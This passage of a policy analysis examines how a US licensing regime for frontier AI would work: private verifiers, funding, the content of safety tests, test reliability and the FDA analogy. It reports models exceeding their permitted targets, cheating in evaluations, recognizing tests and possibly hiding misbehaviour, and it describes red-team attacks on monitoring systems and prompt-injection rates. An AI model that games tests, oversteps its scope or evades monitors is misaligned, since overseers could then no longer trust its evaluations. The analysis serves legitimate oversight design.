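Under Jayapal's framework, Congress itself would charter the largest companies. The president could not dismiss members of Congress, but could veto a charter granted by statute. Members are also poorly placed to judge test results, and a company waiting for its charter would have a strong reason to spend money on their campaigns.

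### How private assessors would work

In the IVO model, the government sets the requirements and private specialists do most of the checking. The model resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed in 2019. Hadfield is also among the experts who advised Newsom. Fathom, which campaigns for the model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill draws on the specialists' expertise and greater capacity.

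An organization that wanted a license would send the Under Secretary a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would recommend and check repairs, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licenses.

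The developer would then hire an IVO for continuing assessment and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get a finding softened before officials read it. A senior person at the IVO would have to certify that the report was accurate and that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary could demand another assessment to check whether the findings could be reproduced. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

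The bill sets firmer limits on financial ties for the yearly compliance auditor than for the IVO. It bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, it requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules and make the organizations disclose their funding sources. Those rules could include the same bans, but the developer would still choose its IVO.

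Credit ratings show how much it can matter who chooses and pays the reviewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Regulators recognized only a few agencies, but those few still competed for the banks' business. Neither official recognition nor the need to protect their reputations stopped the agencies from giving their top rating to huge numbers of securities that later collapsed.

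Company auditing offers a more hopeful precedent, though reform came only after a scandal. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from selling consulting and other services to the energy company Enron than from auditing it. It approved Enron's accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made lead partners change clients after five years, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's board instead of its managers. It also created a board, funded by a levy on listed companies, to inspect auditors. The FRONTIER Act's counterpart to these inspections is the Under Secretary's power to order repeat assessments. The act leaves any ban on consulting or rotation of staff to later regulations.

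*Congress moves at tech pace* presents the GAO's annual check on assessors' independence as a sign that the sponsors have learned from finance. But a yearly report to Congress is a useful but mild remedy for a conflict of interest built into every contract. It would be better for the Under Secretary to assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a common levy. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Auditors who worked under random assignment, central payment and spot checks reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

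The pressure on an IVO could be worse than on a company auditor because an IVO would have so few possible clients. If five developers are large enough to need an IVO and one IVO serves two of them, losing either could cost it half its income. The bill partly offsets this pressure by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to put their doubts in writing, including some of little value.

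Lawsuits would do very little to discipline IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO's careless work contributed to $2 billion of property damage and nobody was hurt, the property owners could not sue it. Immunity may be necessary to get anyone to do this work, since the damages from one disaster could exceed everything an assessor owns. But it leaves the Under Secretary as nearly the only person who can punish a bad assessor, and the president's appointee chooses the Under Secretary.

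Government evaluators avoid the payment problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a policy blueprint that relied on private assessors, suggested that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent with only about five frontier laboratories to assess. Government evaluators do seem more independent of the companies, but the president has much more influence over them than over a private firm's employees. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* may even weaken the job protection of ordinary civil servants. A legislature therefore has more reason to use private evaluators if it worries more about the president than about the companies.

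People who disagree about much else support placing evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called truly independent monitors within these companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them. Amodei's November outline would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", as Common Dreams reported. Such evaluators would learn things that visiting inspectors would not, but working every day with the people they judge could weaken their independence. Bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate them to reduce this risk.

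### Money, staff and the fear of blame

A regulator that depends on yearly appropriations can lose its budget after refusing a powerful company. Charging the companies fees avoids that, but if five developers supply most of the money, each has some leverage over the budget. A compulsory fee set by law reduces that leverage because a company cannot withhold payment in protest, but it does not protect the body from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, yet in February 2025 its acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next instalment.

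The FRONTIER Act has a more basic problem with funding and staffing. Its July text lets the Under Secretary charge large developers enough to cover the cost of the register, but it authorizes no money for the rest of the office's work. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing evaluation unit, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill dropped both provisions and gave the work to a new office. That office would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and which changes to a model count as substantial, and would have to hire most of its staff in the same period.

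Staff shortages matter more as the regulator's powers grow. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that an approval requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and each review takes ten people six weeks. The reviews would take 1,800 person-weeks, which would require 40 full-time evaluators working 45 weeks a year. With 20 evaluators, the body could properly review only half of the models and would have to delay the others or approve them after a superficial look.

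Few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at the companies they would be judging. Federal law bars officials from matters in which they have a financial interest and restricts their contact with their old agency after they leave, but those rules do not automatically cover an IVO's employees. A strict ban on recent industry employees would protect a regulator's independence but exclude many of the best candidates. A more sensible approach would be to make evaluators sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a few years, and pay them well enough that the next job offer is less tempting.

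The need for security clearances narrows the pool further. An assessor must know classified information to judge fully whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, and investigating an applicant for clearance can take months. The IVO provisions of the FRONTIER Act require technical qualifications but do not mention clearances. The Energy Department and the NSA have an advantage here, and either could test models for weapons risks for another regulator that issues the licenses.

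Even a well-staffed regulator may be too cautious. Its leaders will face hearings and probably lose their jobs if it approves a model that helps someone kill a thousand people, but if it delays a model that would have sped up the search for a drug, the patients who die in the meantime will never know. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by asking assessors whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which makes them count what the public would lose without it. The bill also requires the Secretary to give written facts and reasons for a final emergency order, but it requires a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one. The department could avoid the assessment by publishing no methods, so the bill should require it to publish some.

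A regulator's desire to regulate more is easier to contain, and the FRONTIER Act already does much to contain it by banning any lowering of the compute threshold.

The sponsors' best answer to worries about staffing is that the bill covers very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that it focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models and leaves startups alone, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Private assessors are also meant to supply the labour the government lacks. Senator Schiff, whose MONITOR Act also relies on private assessors, argues that depending on voluntary restraint would be worse, because the profit motive and competition between companies and countries make it hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

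These replies are fair, but they hold only if enough qualified assessors appear. Demand for assessors is already rising. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies will therefore be choosing auditors before any federal licensing system exists. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers don't have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the office is slow or nobody qualifies, they will have no duty to hire one.

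## What a safety review tests

An evaluator, whether a civil servant or a private contractor, can judge only what the developer hands over or lets them test. The American bills leave most details of the review to later rules or to the assessors' own plans. For now, the best guide to what a licensing review would involve is the testing that AI companies and outside groups already do, mostly voluntarily.

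### What the developer hands over

A review would start with a file containing the developer's safety framework, a summary of how it trained the model, the results of its own tests and an account of how it protects the weights. Companies already publish much of this in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers the training data, the model's capabilities and how the company decided to release it. It also has a section on decontamination, which means keeping test questions out of the training data. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability being tested.

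The training summary helps reviewers decide what to test most thoroughly. If a developer has rewarded a model for finding flaws in software, for example, reviewers will want a more difficult cyberattack test than usual.

A developer chooses what to include in its system card. OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that under it a laboratory would write its own framework, write the report on it and decide what to withhold. The institute recommended a fixed list of contents and a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator.

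Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows why the private version matters. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests AI models, read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private one. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two versions don't flatly contradict each other, but someone who read only the public one would have been less concerned than the evidence justified.

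### How much access the reviewers get

Reviewers can't test a model properly with only an ordinary customer's access. If the model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, they learn that the refusal worked, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusal, so the reviewers need a version that doesn't refuse.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version. It also answered a questionnaire about its safety practices and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result. But it warned readers not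 to treat the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

METR had much more access at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. That is roughly 28 person-weeks on one question at one company. Anthropic also provided data on training runs, benchmark results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text.

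METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any private information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

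Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a decent reason to keep the details from competitors and the public, but it would be a poor reason to keep them from a licensing body with secure offices and a legal duty of confidentiality.

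Outside evaluators are getting better access to AI companies' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The six can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the study of acceleration.

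During that study, METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information. A licensing body with only a few weeks and access to the finished model could easily settle on the first of those views. But deep access also makes reviewers targets. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

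### The main tests

Companies and researchers in different countries test for broadly similar dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Lab, covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between models. An American review would probably concentrate on fewer of these and add the security of the model's weights.

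**Biological and chemical weapons.** The easiest test is to ask the model questions that a specialist could answer and a novice could not. But a high score is weak evidence of danger, because making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill. A human uplift study tests more directly whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group ordinary internet access, set both the same harmless stand-in task, and compare the results.

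Studies that compare novices working with and without a model are slow and often too small to give a clear answer. Suppose 20 of 40 volunteers succeed at a task with the model and 12 of 40 succeed without it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points. The result is consistent with the model giving no help or more than doubling a novice's chances.

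**Cyberattacks.** Evaluators place the model in a simulated computer network and record how far it gets. These tests are more realistic than a biology exam because the simulation can run the same software that companies use. A computer can often check whether an attack succeeded. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could carry out simulated supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The simulation may lack alert defenders, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-run company.

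To assess whether a model might escape its operator's control, evaluators need to know both what it can do and what it tends to do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but how strong the evidence from a score of zero is depends on the number of attempts. If a model passes 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

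A model that tries to escape also has to get past the people and software watching it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether a company's internal AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. Evaluators can test part of this by attacking the monitoring system. In work published in October 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A METR employee had found weaknesses at Anthropic the same way in March.

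**Safeguards.** Evaluators send the model harmful requests, including disguised ones, and count how often it helps. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so a good test also measures unnecessary refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) pairs each of about 1,000 hostile requests written by experts with a similar harmless one. Scale AI keeps some of the requests private so that developers cannot train on them.

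The result depends heavily on how long the evaluators keep trying. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public set of safety tests called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3 percent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the 2.3 percent rate would imply a chance of about 0.16 percent per attack, and an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks are not independent, but a low success rate within 15 attacks does not show that a model would withstand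 1,000. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

**Protection of the weights.** To judge how well the weights are protected, reviewers inspect the company instead of the model. They check how many employees can copy the weights, whether the company would notice a large transfer of data, and whether hired attackers can get in. The standard should depend on who is likely to try to steal the weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposes five security levels, the lowest for protection against amateurs and the highest for protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These measures don't help with an open-weight model. Reviewers have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards, so the capability tests matter much more.

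### Turning results into a judgment

Developers currently judge their models mostly against thresholds they wrote themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI released them with extra safeguards. Under this kind of framework, crossing a threshold changes the conditions of release but does not necessarily prevent it.

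A licensing body would need a standard of its own. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants the reviewers to answer whether the model is safe to release. That is the right question for the public, but no single test answers it. A simple way of estimating the added risk of deliberate misuse is:

added attacks per year = serious attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success

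Suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts a year and get past the model's safeguards 10 percent of the time, and that the model's help raises their chance of success by one percentage point. The model would add 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from one attack in about 6,000 years to two or three every year.

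Safety tests mainly help estimate the second and third numbers. The first depends on how many people want to commit such an attack. Intelligence agencies know more about that than AI evaluators do, so Sexton is right to want them consulted. For some other risks, reviewers have no such formula. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or AI systems that improve themselves, and noted that OpenAI's blueprint relied on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

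### Testing a model and auditing a company

An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework may never test the model. For example, a framework might require one cyberattack test and allow release if the model scores below 80. If the model scores 79 and the company files the right paperwork, the auditor reports full compliance. The model could still be dangerous because the test was too weak, the threshold was too high, or the company never promised to test for biological weapons.

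The FRONTIER Act reflects this by separating the yearly compliance audit from the IVO's assessment. California relies more on the companies' own plans. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the state's law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices and empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

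Reviewers can also examine the developer's reasoning from evidence to conclusion. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An ordinary compliance audit would probably have recorded that the survey was done without assessing how strong its evidence was.

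Audits are still worth having because a model test can't show that a manager overruled a safety team or that staff ignored an alarm. An approval system needs both audits and model tests, but only the tests bear directly on whether a particular model should go on sale.

### How reliable the tests are in late 2026

A well-designed test can go badly wrong, as happened when METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way.

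| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged, from other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. That inference was reasonable, but a company that lost a license on such evidence would have many grounds to dispute the decision.

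The second problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found signs of this awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that this awareness limited what its alignment tests could show. It also reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Forkast noted that monitors which look only at the model's actions had improved. The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card recorded more signs of this awareness, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI.

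This makes good results harder to interpret. On Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of any model, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. OpenAI's models seem to have gone from cheating unusually often in METR's June test to scoring best in Gray Swan's December test. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, and better training may well explain most of the change. But METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection, and a regulator cannot tell from a score of 0.8 percent which of these happened.

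Even the favourable reading leaves some risk. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying the target rate is very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If a company's agents had 1,000 such chances a day, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean eight dishonest actions.

Large differences between models are more useful. A regulator has good reason to look harder at a model that cheats in half of its tests than at one that cheats in 1 percent, even if neither figure is exact. The tests are also better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a realistic network clearly has that ability, but a model that fails may not have been given enough time or the right tools, or may not have tried. To find out why it failed, evaluators would need records of how the model behaves in real use,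 which METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't provide.

### What the error rates mean for a veto

Even a much better test would make mistakes, and mistakes matter more when officials can block a release. In an invented example, developers submit 50 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

On average, the licensing body would hold 1.8 dangerous models (90 percent of 2) and 4.8 safe ones (10 percent of 48), for a total of 6.6. Only 27 percent of the models it held would be dangerous, because safe models are so common in this example that even a small share of them outnumbers the dangerous ones. The body would also release 0.2 dangerous models on average. If the test's errors are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that the body releases at least one of the two dangerous models.

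A veto could still be worthwhile. If the body permanently refused every model it held, it would prevent the harm from 1.8 dangerous models and lose the benefits of 4.8 safe ones. The harm prevented would outweigh the benefits lost if a dangerous model did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a safe model did good. A model that helped start an epidemic would easily meet that condition, but one that sometimes gave bad legal advice probably would not. This is a strong argument for limiting a veto to catastrophic risks.

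However, permanently refusing a license after one test would be wasteful, because the body could run a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's.

| Rule for holding a model | Dangerous models held | Safe models held | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 1.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Both tests flag it | 1.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Either test flags it | 1.98 | 9.12 | 0.02 |

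Holding a model only when both tests flag it would avoid holding most safe models but nearly double the number of dangerous releases. Holding a model when either test flags it would reduce dangerous releases but hold more safe models. Sexton wants decisions to be time-limited and reversible where possible, which suits a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. The body could require two flags before holding such a model, and monitor it closely after release. For an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after release, one flag should be enough to justify a longer review.

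A second check adds much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. A model that recognizes one artificial task as a test may recognize the next one too. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as incident records from the developer's internal use or a monitored trial with a small number of customers.

The example also assumes a figure, 90 percent, that no regulator currently has. To measure it, evaluators would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous. They could approximate such a set by having developers deliberately train models with hidden bad habits. They could then mix these with ordinary models and count how many a separate team finds. A licensing body should run trials like this before it relies on a test to refuse anyone a license, and repeat them as new models get better at recognizing tests.

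## Whether the body could also judge effectiveness

People who want a licensing body for AI often compare it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lets a company sell a new drug in the United States only after the company has shown that the drug is safe and effective. Testing AI models for safety is already hard. Having to judge effectiveness too would make the body's job much larger, and it isn't obvious what that judgment would involve for a general-purpose model.

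### How effectiveness entered drug law

The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let federal officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but not block them before they were sold, as Carpenter and Ezell recount in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). One early target was Clark Stanley, who sold a "snake oil" liniment. Officials tested it in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley was fined $20, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA for Artificial Intelligence*.

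In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could go ahead. The American AI Security Act has a similar default for developers when the government misses its deadline.

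Congress added an effectiveness requirement for drugs in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies now needed the FDA's positive approval and had to show, through well-controlled studies, that a drug has the effect "it purports or is represented to have" when people use it as the label directs. The FDA decides whether the evidence supports the claim the company has chosen to make.

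The FDA applied the new requirement to about 3,400 products that had reached the market under the safety-only rule and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

Each drug trial concerns a stated use, or indication, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. The FDA then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for that use. Thalidomide is too dangerous to use as a sedative for pregnant women, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

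### Effective at what?

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's indication, the condition the drug is meant to treat. Customers use the model to translate letters, write software and ask medical questions. A regulator could test it on each task and average the results, but the average would depend on the weight given to each task. Suppose model A gets 95 percent of translations and 60 percent of medical questions right, while model B gets 80 percent of both right. If four-fifths of the use is translation and the rest is medical, A averages 88 percent, above B's 80. If the proportions are reversed, A averages 67 percent, below B. Nobody knows the mix before release, and it can change afterwards.

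The FDA's system tolerates some uncertainty about use, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose and often do. But doctors have medical training and can lose their licenses, which is not true of most people who ask a chatbot about a rash. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the medical professions and the threat of lawsuits help control how people use drugs after approval, and that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

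"Effective" could mean three different things for an AI model. The first is that the model does what its maker claims. If a developer advertises that its model finds 90 percent of the security flaws in a program, testers can check. This meaning is closest to the 1962 standard for drugs, but a developer could avoid most of the burden by claiming only that its model is a helpful assistant. A drug company can't do this, because it must name a use to get approval. The Federal Trade Commission can also punish false advertising without a licensing system.

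Effectiveness could instead mean that a model's benefits justify its risks. The body could not add up all the benefits of a general-purpose model, since customers will invent many of its uses after release. Comparing the model with those already on sale is more practical. If a new model writes slightly better software than its rivals but gives much more help with designing a pathogen, the public would lose little by waiting for better safeguards.

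Finally, "effective" could refer to the safeguards, for example whether a model still refuses to help make a nerve agent after hundreds of attempts to trick it. Evaluators already have methods for testing this, though imperfect ones.

The current proposals focus mostly on dangers and safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, assessors would judge a developer's measures for achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Auditors under Senator Cantwell's plan would also check safeguards. Under Jayapal's framework, high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act would also have assessors weigh expected benefits against catastrophic risk, but a developer would not need to prove that its model is good at any particular task.

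In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similarly limited standards body that would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. He also expected companies to welcome the "frontier" label as a mark of prestige. That prestige could mislead customers, who might assume that a model that passed a bioweapons test also gives good tax advice. A license should therefore state plainly which risks the reviewers examined.

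### Evidence where the use is fixed

Effectiveness is much easier to measure when an AI system has one job. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also use the software's findings in their decisions, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

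Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* presents them alongside the earlier detection figures.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
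| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group also needed 44 percent less reading by radiologists. To interpret the rise in sensitivity, it helps to know how researchers calculate it:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers found between screenings)

The figures in the table show that about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI support and 1.8 without it. That agrees with the reported fall of 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Even with no fall, sensitivity would have risen to about 78 percent because the radiologists found more cancers at screening. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The European paper takes this as a sign that finding them was of real benefit, which it would not be if they grew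 too slowly to do harm. On a cautious reading, AI-supported screening was at least as good as the usual method and took much less work.

The researchers could show this because they had a single task, an established method to compare the software with, and a way to learn later which women had cancer. They also needed almost five years from enrolling the first women in April 2021 to publishing the full results. By then the software's maker had a newer version, which gave the top risk score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, against 87.1 percent for the version in the trial. The two versions did about equally well on cancers that appeared between screenings. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a trial of this length would usually produce good evidence about a model that is no longer sold.

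### How the FDA reviews medical AI

The FDA had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Most did not need a trial like the Swedish one, because their makers generally showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which often takes much less evidence. The FDA had cleared the software used in the Swedish trial well before the full results arrived, so clearance doesn't necessarily mean that a large trial has shown a benefit to patients.

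Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a company building a medical device on someone else's general-purpose model must evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. This largely solves the problem that a general-purpose model has no single use, or indication, for which to judge its effectiveness. If the device is a tool that summarizes chest X-rays for radiologists, the FDA can assess whether it summarizes them well.

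Generative AI makes even this harder, because users can type anything and the same question can produce different answers. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The FDA stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a change of policy. It would rate risk on two scales (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). One measures the harm from relying on a wrong answer, and the other runs from giving information to acting fully autonomously. A score for future heart risk, for instance, gives a patient less direction than an instruction to go to the emergency room. A chatbot may move from giving information to giving such instructions during a single conversation (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

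The FDA is considering a "competency-based" review, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its medical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, such as a "shadow deployment", where the device works on live cases but its answers don't affect anyone's care. Riskier devices might need a clinical study that follows patients over time.

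The FDA must also choose whom to compare an AI device with. *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agency suggested either a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. For example, a device that is right in 85 percent of cases would pass if the median clinician is right in 80 percent, but fail if the panel is right in 92 percent. For a general-purpose model, regulators would face this choice for every task, and for some tasks, such as keeping a lonely person company, they would struggle to decide who is qualified to be on the panel.

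The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That suits software that keeps changing, but the FDA's record with drugs is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. An AI licensing body that wants to rely on later evidence should make the license expire unless the evidence arrives.

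Another difficulty is that a medical device built on an AI model may behave differently after the model's developer updates it. The FDA already lets device makers get some planned changes approved in advance. The discussion paper also raises the idea of a voluntary file in which a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information for device makers to cite in their applications. A frontier licensing body would already hold much of that information, and sharing it with the FDA would spare developers some duplicate work.

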